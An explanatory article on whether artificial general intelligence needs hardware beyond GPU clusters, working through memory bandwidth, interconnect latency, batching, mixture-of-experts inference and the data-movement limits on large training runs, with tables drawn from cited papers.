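# Whether AGI needs hardware beyond GPU clusters, and what that means for who can build it

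## What does it mean to say that AGI needs exotic hardware?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people do. The companies trying to build it train and run their models almost entirely on GPU clusters, which are groups of thousands of chips, descended from video game graphics processors, that work together as one machine. Some researchers argue that GPU clusters calculate very fast but move data too slowly for AGI, which will require computers with a different architecture, possibly one closer to the brain's.

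### What is in a GPU cluster

A neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called weights, and running the network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). A GPU-class accelerator is a chip built for this multiplication, with fast memory stacked beside it. A GPU cluster is many such chips connected by a fast network. Five quantities determine the cluster's speed, and each has a counterpart in a restaurant kitchen.

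FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip does arithmetic. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), an online textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, puts Nvidia's H100 chip at about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The speed depends heavily on the number format. Nvidia rates its newer Rubin chip at 4,000 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion with 4-bit ones.

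Memory capacity is how many bytes a chip can keep close by, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can read or write. Latency is the wait between requesting data and receiving it. This wait is much the same however small the request, and more bandwidth does not shorten it, just as widening a pantry door does not shorten a cook's walk to fetch an egg. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an accelerator, has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules but similar or slightly worse latency, according to John Hennessy's Stanford lecture slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026). A single read takes roughly 10 to 100 billionths of a second, according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

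When a computation is too big for one chip, several chips share it and exchange intermediate results over links called the interconnect. The interconnect has its own bandwidth and latency, and it carries much less data per second than a chip's connection to its own memory. A Rubin chip reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), exchanges data with the other 71 chips in its rack at 3 TB/s, and reaches the rest of the data centre at 0.45 TB/s.

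For comparison, Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists the gaming card as having 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory and no NVLink, the company's fast chip-to-chip connection. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* gives its memory bandwidth as up to 1.8 TB/s.

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | no NVLink |
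| One Rubin chip | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s within the rack |
| Rack of 72 Rubin chips | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 216 TB/s in total |
| 100-megawatt site, 40,000 Rubin chips | 12,000 TB | 800,000 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s per chip between racks |

A single Rubin chip has nine times the gaming card's memory and about eleven times its bandwidth, which is a smaller gap than one might expect. Most of a cluster's advantage comes from joining so many chips together.

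### Where "exotic" begins

In an answer to the forum question *Which variables are most important for predicting and influencing how AI goes?*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes remarked that any algorithm can run on any hardware, but every algorithm runs faster and uses less energy on hardware designed for it. Whether hardware counts as "exotic" is therefore a matter of degree. Gaming PCs are at the ordinary end of the scale, followed by GPU clusters.

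Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) belong with the GPU cluster, although Google designed them specially for neural networks. The textbook *How To Scale Your Model* describes a TPU as a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of high-bandwidth memory. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a set of notes on that textbook, describes a modern GPU in nearly the same words. Hennessy's slides list the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, with 192 GB of memory and 7.4 TB/s of bandwidth, while Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB and roughly 8 TB/s, according to *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026). When the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis ran language models on both, with each user receiving 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, Ironwood produced 9,364 tokens per second per chip and the B200 produced 8,903, though Nvidia's chips kept up or led in most other settings.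 If the way one of these chips moves data put AGI out of reach, the same limit would apply to the other.

Specialised digital chips are harder to classify. The survey by Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, covers field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the owner can rewire; application-specific chips, whose circuits are fixed for one task; and "language processing units", which aim to produce tokens with a short and predictable delay. The companies Groq and Cerebras filled very large chips with SRAM, fast memory on the processor itself. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew this memory and that both companies had to add external memory. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips to work beside its Rubin racks. Since these machines run existing neural networks in ordinary digital arithmetic, it makes more sense to count them as conventional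 hardware than as exotic hardware.

Hardware is exotic, then, if it abandons clocked digital arithmetic on large matrices. Neuromorphic chips are modelled on the brain. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) defines them as chips that keep memory and calculation in the same place and activate a processing element only when a signal reaches it. Xu and colleagues warn that the energy savings shrink when many elements are active at once. Analogue computers use the physics of a device, such as a current through a resistor, to do low-precision arithmetic. This takes very little energy, but *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists noise, mismatched components and calibration among the drawbacks, and converting signals to digital form and back can use up much of the energy saved.

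Optical computers calculate or communicate with light. Mishra (2026), in *The Dimensionality Gap*, notes that a single light channel carrying 100 wavelengths can reach 100 destinations at once. There is still no good optical memory, so the weights have to be stored electronically. For now, Mishra would use light mainly to carry messages.

### Large messages and small ones

Advocates of brain-like hardware often favour message-passing machines, in which many small processors, each with its own memory, work by sending one another short messages. GPU clusters also pass messages constantly. When a matrix is too large for one chip, several chips each multiply a slice of it and then exchange partial results. The two kinds of machine differ in the size and number of the messages they send.

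On a link that carries 100 GB per second with a delay of one microsecond, a single 100 GB message takes about one second, and the delay is negligible. If the same data travels as a billion 100-byte messages, each of which has to wait for the one before, the delays alone add up to about 17 minutes. Software can bundle small messages or send them in parallel, but only when none depends on the result of another. A computation that consists of short dependent exchanges will therefore run badly on a GPU cluster, however much bandwidth the cluster has.

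Ordinary chatbots already have a milder form of this problem. Engineers designed AI supercomputer networks for training, which sends large messages, so they prioritized bandwidth over latency. Ma and Patterson point out that a language model generating an answer one token at a time sends small, frequent messages, for which latency matters more.

### Impossible, too costly or second best

"AGI needs exotic hardware" can mean that AGI is impossible on GPU clusters, that it is possible but too slow or expensive, or only that other machines would do it better. People switch between these meanings, sometimes within a single paper.

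The claim that no GPU cluster could ever be an AGI is very hard to defend. A general-purpose computer can simulate any other digital computer, given enough time and memory, and can approximate analogue ones closely. Anyone making the claim has to name something in intelligence that such a simulation would miss, which is an argument about minds more than about chips. Mishra comes close to this position in the paper's opening pages, describing the mismatch between brains and GPUs as an architectural incompatibility, and derives the minimum wiring, memory bandwidth and energy needed to emulate a brain. But Mishra later describes these results as "lower bounds, not impossibility proofs", and accepts that a cluster of roughly 10,000 to a million GPUs could in principle exceed them. Mishra also leaves open that AGI might come from language models, without brain emulation. The paper's argument is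 therefore about the resources needed for one route to AGI.

Arguments about cost depend on prices, which change. Mishra considers a cluster of that size impractical, but the 100-megawatt site in Nvidia's specifications holds 40,000 GPUs, which is already within the range. Whether an AGI is too slow also depends on what it is for. An AGI that thought at a hundredth of human speed would be useless in conversation, but it might still be worth running to find a mathematical proof that nobody else could.

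The mildest claim is that other machines would do the job better, and it has the most support among hardware specialists. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by authors from universities and from firms including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, identifies data movement as the dominant bottleneck. It calls for a thousandfold gain in efficiency within ten years, partly through memory-centred, analogue and photonic designs. Even if all of this is right, AGI could still arrive first on GPUs.

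Much also depends on which algorithm produces general intelligence. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) proposes an AGI design called topological memory, which works on long strings of bits instead of matrices. The proposed "post-GPU hardware" would go further than putting processors in or near the memory, by having the memory itself do the computing. GPUs are a poor fit if that design is right, but a good fit if large neural networks are enough, because GPUs and neural networks developed together. Even for topological memory, the special hardware is for speed, since the algorithm's first prototype ran in Mathematica, a standard mathematics program.

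A single AGI running on a GPU cluster would refute the claim that AGI is impossible on such hardware. It would also show that at least one owner could afford it, but it would not be evidence against the claim that a better machine exists.

### Training or running, the first AGI or a later one

Training, which sets a model's weights, processes many tokens at once and keeps the arithmetic units busy. Inference uses the finished model, and its decode stage, which produces the answer token by token, spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Ma and Patterson write that no GPU or TPU had yet been designed solely for language-model inference, and that the inference versions were scaled-down training systems.

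An AGI could therefore need exotic hardware for training but not for running, or the reverse. If only training needed it, the owner of the rare machine would make the first AGI, but anyone who obtained the weights could run it on common chips. If only running needed it, perhaps because the AGI had to react very quickly, many groups could train one but few could use it.

The first AGI is also likely to need more hardware than its successors, because first versions of software are usually wasteful and later work makes them more efficient. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, asks only what it would take to run an AGI after a few years of such improvement, and thinks one gaming PC would probably be enough. Even if that is right, the first AGI might need nearly all of the world's largest cluster. Byrnes doubts it will be that large, because people do far more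 experimenting on small clusters than on giant ones, and a startup or university group could come upon a much better algorithm. This argument has some force if AGI comes from a new kind of algorithm, but less if it grows out of today's language models, whose developers already work at the largest scale they can pay for.

Differing definitions of AGI add to the confusion. Hennessy's slides describe AGI as broad reasoning at the level of a human expert. Byrnes requires the ability to invent new science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. When Byrnes wrote, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected an AGI matching humans to need about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, more than 3,000 times Byrnes's figure, even though their test for AGI was easier than his. Byrnes suspects that a huge language model might pass their test by brute force, whereas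 an AI of von Neumann's ability would need new ideas that would also make it more efficient.

The case for exotic hardware depends most on whether "AGI" includes physical work, and it is much stronger if the term covers more than cognitive work. A program that writes legal briefs can wait a second for its data, but a robot catching a falling glass cannot, and it may have to carry its own computer and battery. Chen and colleagues single out robots for their strict demands on energy and response time.

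The hardware AGI needs affects who can build it. If it takes a machine that only one or two firms know how to make, those firms and their governments will decide who gets one. If GPU clusters are enough, anyone who can pay for tens of thousands of accelerators and the power to run them could try to build it. If ordinary computers are enough, almost anyone could do it, and laws that work by controlling hardware would have little effect.

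## Why do memory and delay, not arithmetic, limit how fast large models run?

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The arithmetic units are then idle most of the time because the chip's memory cannot supply the model's weights fast enough.

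### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

To produce a token, a chip takes a list of numbers through the model's layers in order, multiplying it by each layer's weights. The processor doesn't have room to keep those weights between tokens. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) puts the H100's on-chip cache at 50 megabytes, whereas a large model's weights take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes. The chip therefore has to fetch every weight it uses from HBM again for each token.

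It has to fetch the stored context as well. For every token of the prompt and of the answer so far, the model keeps some intermediate results so that it need not work them out again. Engineers call this store the KV cache (for "key-value"), and it grows with each token. Together the two kinds of data set a minimum time for each pass through the model:

time per token ≥ (bytes of weights used + bytes of stored context) ÷ memory bandwidth

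Nvidia's B200 chip has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. If a model uses 50 billion weights per token, at one byte each, the chip needs about 6 milliseconds to read those 50 GB, so a single user gets at most 160 tokens per second. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 100 billion FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a generous figure for this chip, that arithmetic takes a hundredth of a millisecond. Arithmetic units a thousand times faster would make no noticeable difference to the user.

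Prefill differs from decode because one reading of the weights serves every token in the prompt. The usual estimate of prefill time, given in *MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026), is twice the number of weights times the number of prompt tokens, divided by the FLOP/s that the chip achieves. In the example, a 10,000-token prompt takes a tenth of a second, while writing an answer of the same length takes more than a minute. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *FengHuang*, a hardware proposal from Microsoft Research, that Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP in decode as in prefill.

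*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies the bound to a model with 70 billion weights on a B200 and gets at most 57 tokens per second with 16-bit weights and 229 with 4-bit weights. A flagship phone running a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights can reach at most 19 tokens per second. Cutting the weights from 16 bits to 4 raises the speed limit about as much as two generations of Nvidia hardware did, from the A100 to the B200, when bandwidth grew about fourfold.

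Real systems fall short of the bound, sometimes by a lot. *Weight Placement Is Not Enough* (2026) tested decoding on two servers that used ordinary processors instead of GPUs. The fastest existing software used only 24–46% of the available memory bandwidth. A new version used 63–78% on the same hardware by spending less time synchronizing the processors. Much of the earlier shortfall was therefore time spent waiting.

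Software can also get more than one token out of each reading of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those it accepts. The answers have the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written them alone. Erdil calculates that this doubles the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost per token, if the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a similar method into its V3 model and got 1.8 times as many tokens per second.

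### Sharing one reading among many users

After a chip fetches a layer's weights from memory, it can apply them to many users' tokens before fetching the next layer's. This technique, called batching, spreads the time spent on each fetch across many users, and it is the main reason chatbots are affordable.

Erdil derives the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights: bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth). For the example chip, this is 625 users. Up to that point, each extra user adds almost no time, so total output rises from 160 tokens per second with one user to 100,000 with 625. Measured results show batching on this scale. The SemiAnalysis result for the B200, 8,903 tokens per second with 20 for each user, implies about 445 users per chip.

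Larger batches make each user wait a little longer but can produce far more tokens per watt. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia study of theoretical limits, models Llama 3 70B on a large group of chips with short contexts. In that model, reducing each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second yields nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. How large a batch an operator can run depends on how long its users will wait. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives 50–100 milliseconds per token as the usual target for interactive services. An AI that works overnight with nobody watching could accept longer delays and run in larger batches.

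This arrangement works less well with long contexts. All the users share the weights, but each has a separate KV cache, which the chip must read for that user alone. Davies and colleagues estimate that one user of Llama 3.1 405B with a 64,000-token context needs a 15.75 GB cache, and that 32 such users need 504 GB, which is more than the model's weights take up. Newer designs need much less. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the Llama model at the same precision. Even with a cache as small as DeepSeek's, the example chip slows down sharply as contexts grow. The table assumes the chip has 192 GB of memory, like a B200.

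| Users | Context per user | Data read per step | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negligible | 50 GB | 160 | 160 |
| 625 | negligible | 50 GB | 160 | 100,000 |
| 625 | 1,000 tokens | 94 GB | 85 | 53,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 tokens | 190 GB | 42 | 840 |

With 100,000-token contexts, only 20 users fit in memory, and the chip's total output is more than 98% lower than with 1,000-token contexts. This matters for AI agents, whose contexts may hold the record of a whole day's work. Patel and Singh write that attention, the step in which a model reads its stored context, remains limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, but DeepSeek's design can be an exception. Erdil points out that its compression shrinks the data but quadruples the arithmetic in this step, so arithmetic can become the limit again with long contexts. The design uses more arithmetic, which GPUs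 have in excess, to reduce the demand for memory bandwidth, which they lack.

Mixture-of-experts models also gain less from batching, at least when batches are small. Such a model divides most of its weights into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, picking 8 experts out of 256 in each layer, plus one that every token uses. For a single user, this means far fewer weights to read from memory. But different users' tokens need different experts, so each new user adds more weights to read.

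According to Erdil, if tokens choose their experts at random, a batch of *b* tokens needs an expected share of 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)ᵇ of the experts, where *s* is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. For DeepSeek-V3, *s* is 32, so one user needs 3% of the experts, ten users need 27% and a hundred need 96%. Ten users therefore require almost nine times as much reading from memory as one, so sharing saves little. Once the batch is large enough to use nearly all the experts, more users add little reading, but keeping each expert fully busy takes about 32 times as many users as an ordinary model would need. Operators with that much traffic can achieve high throughput. In the model of Davies and colleagues, 128 chips produce up to 1.5 million tokens per second with DeepSeek-V3 and short contexts, over four times as many as with Llama 3.1 405B.

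### The memory wall

Chip designers have long found it easier to speed up arithmetic than memory, and they call the widening gap the memory wall. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The arithmetic figure is for 64-bit operations, which matter more to scientific computing than to AI. The gap also widened in Google's TPUs, whose 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 50-fold from the second generation to the seventh while bandwidth rose 12-fold, according to Hennessy's Stanford slides.

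Patel and Singh find that arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold from the A100 of 2020 to the B200, while memory bandwidth grew about fourfold. Dividing arithmetic speed by bandwidth gives the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. The table uses Patel and Singh's figures for the first three chips and Nvidia's for Rubin.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte read |
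|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 296 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |

Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing, but at 16 bits it has narrowed since the H100 because Nvidia put more and faster memory beside its chips. At 4 bits it is still widening, from roughly 1,200 operations per byte on the B200 to 1,800 on Rubin. The size of the gap matters more than the trend. Patel and Singh put decode for a single user at only one or two operations per byte, so even the lowest ratio in the table is about a hundred times too high for it.

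Memory capacity has also fallen further behind arithmetic. Li and colleagues calculate that the arithmetic Nvidia's GPUs can do per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold from the 2017 V100 to the GB200. Meanwhile, the arithmetic models need per token, for each byte of memory they occupy, fell by about a factor of ten between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, largely because of mixture-of-experts designs. As a result, operators buy GPUs for their memory and leave much of the arithmetic capacity idle.

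High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is expensive, and Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to manufacture and package. Ordinary DDR4 memory fell in price by about half on both measures between 2022 and 2025. Demand pushed up the price of every kind of memory in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the prices of HBM and ordinary memory to diverge again in the long run. Memory dies are also improving more slowly. Manufacturers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling, which began in 2014, will take more than ten years.

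Moving data uses energy too. Patel and Singh cite estimates of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. The estimates come from an older generation of chips, but the gap explains why a processor can use a lot of power while calculating very little.

To address this large mismatch, Ma and Patterson propose several different chip designs, including stacked flash memory and processors placed next to the memory. They argue that today's accelerators are poorly suited to decode, but don't suggest that they are incapable of it.

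### Splitting a model over more chips

The simplest way to get more bandwidth is to use more chips. If eight chips each hold an eighth of every layer's weights, together they can read the whole layer in an eighth of the time. But they then have to exchange partial results several times per layer, for dozens of layers, for every token.

The messages between chips are small. In DeepSeek-V3, the list of numbers for one token has about 7,000 entries, which take up 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A link that carries 900 GB per second could transmit that in about 16 billionths of a second, but each hop between chips takes about a microsecond, some 60 times longer. Doubling the link's bandwidth would therefore save almost no time, which is why Ma and Patterson think latency matters more than interconnect bandwidth in decode.

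Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the waiting time, so there is an ideal number of chips even when cost doesn't matter. In Erdil's simple formula, each layer requires four exchanges, and the delay of each exchange rises with the square root of the number of chips. For the example model, with 60 layers and one microsecond per hop, the formula gives the following times for a single user.

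| Chips | Reading weights | Waiting for the network | Total per token | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 ms | 0 | 6.25 ms | 160 |
| 4 | 1.56 ms | 0.48 ms | 2.04 ms | 490 |
| 9 | 0.69 ms | 0.96 ms | 1.65 ms | 604 |
| 16 | 0.39 ms | 1.44 ms | 1.83 ms | 546 |
| 64 | 0.10 ms | 3.36 ms | 3.46 ms | 289 |

Nine chips are nearly four times as fast as one, but sixty-four are slower than four. In practice, engineers would connect that many chips in a tree, which has shorter delays than the formula assumes. In the same formula, halving the network delay cuts the best achievable time by about 37% when the ideal group of chips is large, while doubling the memory bandwidth cuts it by 21% and faster arithmetic doesn't reduce it. Erdil concludes that delay between chips limits large services more than memory bandwidth does, contrary to the impression people get from running models on a single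 device at home.

How soon adding chips stops increasing speed depends on the network. In Erdil's fuller model, which uses the delays in Nvidia's own communication software, including a fixed 6.8 microseconds per exchange, Llama 3.1 405B peaks at 122 tokens per second on 48 H100s, even with speculative decoding. Davies and colleagues assume delays of only 1.5 microseconds for large groups of chips, and their estimated speeds are still rising at 128 chips. They estimate that Llama 3.1 405B would run at 86 tokens per second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. The model is therefore only nine times as fast with 16 times as many chips, and at 128 chips they spend roughly two-fifths of each step waiting for one another.

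Bandwidth matters more with large batches, because the messages are bigger. Zhao and colleagues consider DeepSeek-V3 with one expert and 32 tokens per device. Over InfiniBand, a common data-centre network that gives each device 50 GB per second, sending tokens to their experts and back would take at least 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB per second links inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the minimum would be 0.82 milliseconds, or about 1,200 tokens per second. Bandwidth accounts for almost all the difference in this case, which qualifies Ma and Patterson's diagnosis but does not refute it, because the calculation leaves out latency. Each transfer on the faster links takes only about three microseconds, so three microseconds of latency would double the time.

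Davies and colleagues estimate that faster memory and better networks could bring large models to 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for each user, even with long contexts. They write that to reach 10,000, developers would have to change the algorithms by using smaller models, shortening contexts or producing more tokens in parallel.

### When would slowness limit ability?

None of these limits prevents a GPU cluster from running a very large model. A B200 can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds, and so can an H100, which has less memory and less bandwidth. A model a hundred times larger needs a hundred times as many chips to hold it, but those chips also bring a hundred times the bandwidth. If they all read at once, the reading still takes 24 milliseconds, plus network delay. Larger models therefore cost much more to run but need not be much slower. Memory and delay determine how quickly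 a model answers and at what price, but they would limit what it can do only if some further condition held.

One such condition is that general intelligence needs a different kind of algorithm. Language models read their weights in a fixed order, so the chip can request data well before it needs them, and memory latency hardly matters. Latency would matter if each read depended on the result of the last, as when a person follows a chain of associations. Ma and Patterson put HBM at 32 bytes per read, with a delay of 10 to 100 billionths of a second. At that rate, a single chain of dependent reads would receive between 0.3 and 3 GB per second from a chip that can deliver 8,000. Running many independent chains at once would recover much of the loss, so only an algorithm that cannot be divided this way would be so slow. Nobody has shown that intelligence requires such an algorithm, and new algorithms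 could just as well suit GPUs. Ma and Patterson note that diffusion models, which produce all of their output together and then refine it in steps, mainly need more arithmetic, which GPUs have plenty of.

Slowness would also matter if a task required a very long chain of thought by a deadline. At 160 tokens per second, a million tokens of reasoning take under two hours, and a billion take 72 days. The nine-chip group in the example would need 19 days for the billion, and adding chips would not shorten that. Copies of the model can work side by side, but they cannot speed up reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. This is no obstacle for most office work, since people speak at two or three words per second and a model on a single chip can already write about fifty times faster.

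Faster decoding would most likely make models more capable by speeding up their training. Developers improve reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The model produces each attempt by decoding, and Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these samples a critical bottleneck. Developers can run thousands of attempts in one batch, so the limit is mainly money. But if a single attempt takes a week, as it might for a model learning to carry out a research project, the developer has to wait a week to find out whether it worked, however many chips the cluster has.

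## How large a model can a GPU cluster train?

Training keeps the arithmetic units busier than decode does, but moving data also limits it once enough chips share the work. Developers want a run to finish within months, so a larger run needs more chips. Each chip then does a smaller piece of the work and must exchange results more often. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimate that a three-month run on H100 chips starts to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and becomes impossible at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

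### Four ways to share the work

A cluster trains a language model by repeating the same step. It passes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, forward through the model's layers to predict each next token. It then works backward through the layers to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error. These changes together are called the gradient. The cluster updates the weights and starts on the next batch.

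In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups have to add their gradients together before updating the weights, so each copy receives about two numbers for every weight. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per number, each copy receives about 4 terabytes, but only once per batch.

Tensor parallelism, which also speeds up decode, splits weight matrices across chips. The chips have to combine their results after every one or two matrix multiplications. This requires more frequent communication than any other method, so engineers usually limit it to chips joined by the fastest links.

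Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers. A token's list of numbers crosses the network only when it passes from one group's layers to the next, so network traffic is low, but the later groups are idle until work reaches them. Engineers therefore split the batch into "microbatches" and feed them in one after another. With *p* groups and *m* microbatches, each group is idle for (*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time. Eight groups would be idle 88% of the time with one microbatch and 11% with 56. A newer schedule eliminates this idle time if there are at least 2*p* − 1 microbatches, but it uses about twice the memory.

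Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, places different experts on different chips. In nearly every layer, each token's list of numbers goes to the chip holding the expert that will process it.

Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B trained on 4,096 GPUs, with 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 pipeline stages and each stage into 8 tensor slices. The number of GPUs is the product of these three numbers, but the traffic from each method depends mainly on its own number. Using all the methods moderately therefore creates less traffic than using one heavily. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an operator using 16 times as many GPUs would minimize traffic by doubling the copies, doubling the stages and quadrupling the slices.

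### What has to happen in order

Each layer must wait for the previous layer to finish processing a token before it can start on that token, no matter how many chips the cluster has. The backward pass has the same constraint in reverse. Batches must also run one after another, because each one uses the weights that the previous one updated.

Using fewer, larger batches gets around the second constraint, up to a point. The gradient from a batch is an estimate, like an opinion poll, and a larger sample makes it more accurate. Once the estimate is good enough to show which way to adjust the weights, more tokens add computation but little information. The critical batch size is the point where returns start to diminish. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the batch size at which training takes 20% more steps than it would if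 doubling the batch always halved the number of steps.

In training runs of models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights, the critical batch size depended mostly on how much text the model trained on. By the fitted formulas, ten times as much text allows batches about three times as large, but ten times as many weights, with the same text, allows batches only about 1.2 times as large. A developer with ten times as much text therefore needs more than three times as many steps, and to meet the same deadline, it has to run each step more than three times as fast.

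### Where efficiency falls

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this trade-off with a simplified language model, a stack of layers with two matrix multiplications each. They left out smaller operations, including most of attention, and assumed that chips never fail, so their limits are probably somewhat too high. For each size of training run, they tried every combination of the forms of parallelism to find the smallest cluster that could finish within three months. They assumed 20 training tokens per weight, the "Chinchilla" ratio that DeepMind researchers found in 2022 to make the best use of a given amount of computation.

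Efficiency eventually falls as a run spreads over more chips because each chip multiplies smaller matrices, which need more data for each operation. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data only by a factor of four. At 8-bit precision, an H100 needs matrices about 900 numbers on each side to keep its arithmetic units busy. With smaller matrices, it has to wait for data from its own memory or the network.

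On H100s, a training run can reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a model with roughly 15 trillion weights, before utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The limit for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because arithmetic speed improved more than memory and network speed between the two chips. Larger runs are still possible, but each added chip speeds up training by less than the last.

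### The latency wall

Delay sets a harder limit. With enough chips, the arithmetic in each layer takes almost no time, but every matrix multiplication still needs a few microseconds to start, finish and send its result. A larger model needs more steps in the same three months, and eventually these delays alone use up all the time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an account of the same work from the research institute where Erdil was then employed, gives the limit as:

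number of weights ≤ (training time × tokens per batch) ÷ (80 × number of layers × delay per multiplication)

The 80 comes from 20 tokens per weight and four multiplications per layer, two forward and two backward.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each pass through a layer takes 20 microseconds. Each batch makes 100 forward and 100 backward layer passes, so it takes at least 4 milliseconds on any number of chips. Three months is 7.9 million seconds, long enough for about 2 billion batches. If each batch has 4 million tokens, the model trains on 7.9 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for about 390 trillion weights at 20 tokens per weight. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the total is roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

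These values are close to the published ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers and 9 microseconds per multiplication, which makes 3.6 milliseconds per batch, while Epoch AI's example has 120 layers and takes 4.3 milliseconds. Both use batches of 4 million tokens, as GPT-3 and Falcon-180B did. About half of the 9 microseconds is the minimum time for a multiplication, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even tiny ones took 4.5 microseconds on an A100. The rest is an allowance for network delay. It is generous to GPUs because it assumes that the delay does not grow with the number of chips, when it does grow slowly in the software that usually handles these exchanges.

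The result is sensitive to such choices because the limit on FLOP varies with the squares of the time, batch size, depth and delay. Doubling the delay lowers the limit by a factor of four. The paper describes its estimate as good only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The result also depends on the Chinchilla rule. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per weight, the 2 billion batches in the example would be enough for a model only a tenth as large, and the limit would fall to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

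Developers would probably run out of money before reaching the wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 H100 rental prices. A three-month training run at the wall would take about 2.4 billion H100s working at full speed.

### Better networks or bigger batches

The next table shows how far different changes would move the point where efficiency starts to fall when H100s train a model without experts. The baseline has fast links within groups of eight chips and an ordinary data-centre network between groups.

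| Change to the baseline | Efficiency starts to fall at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links and ten times shorter delays | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and ten times shorter delays | 9 × 10³¹ |
| Batches that grow as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batches that grow as DeepSeek reported | 3 × 10³³ |

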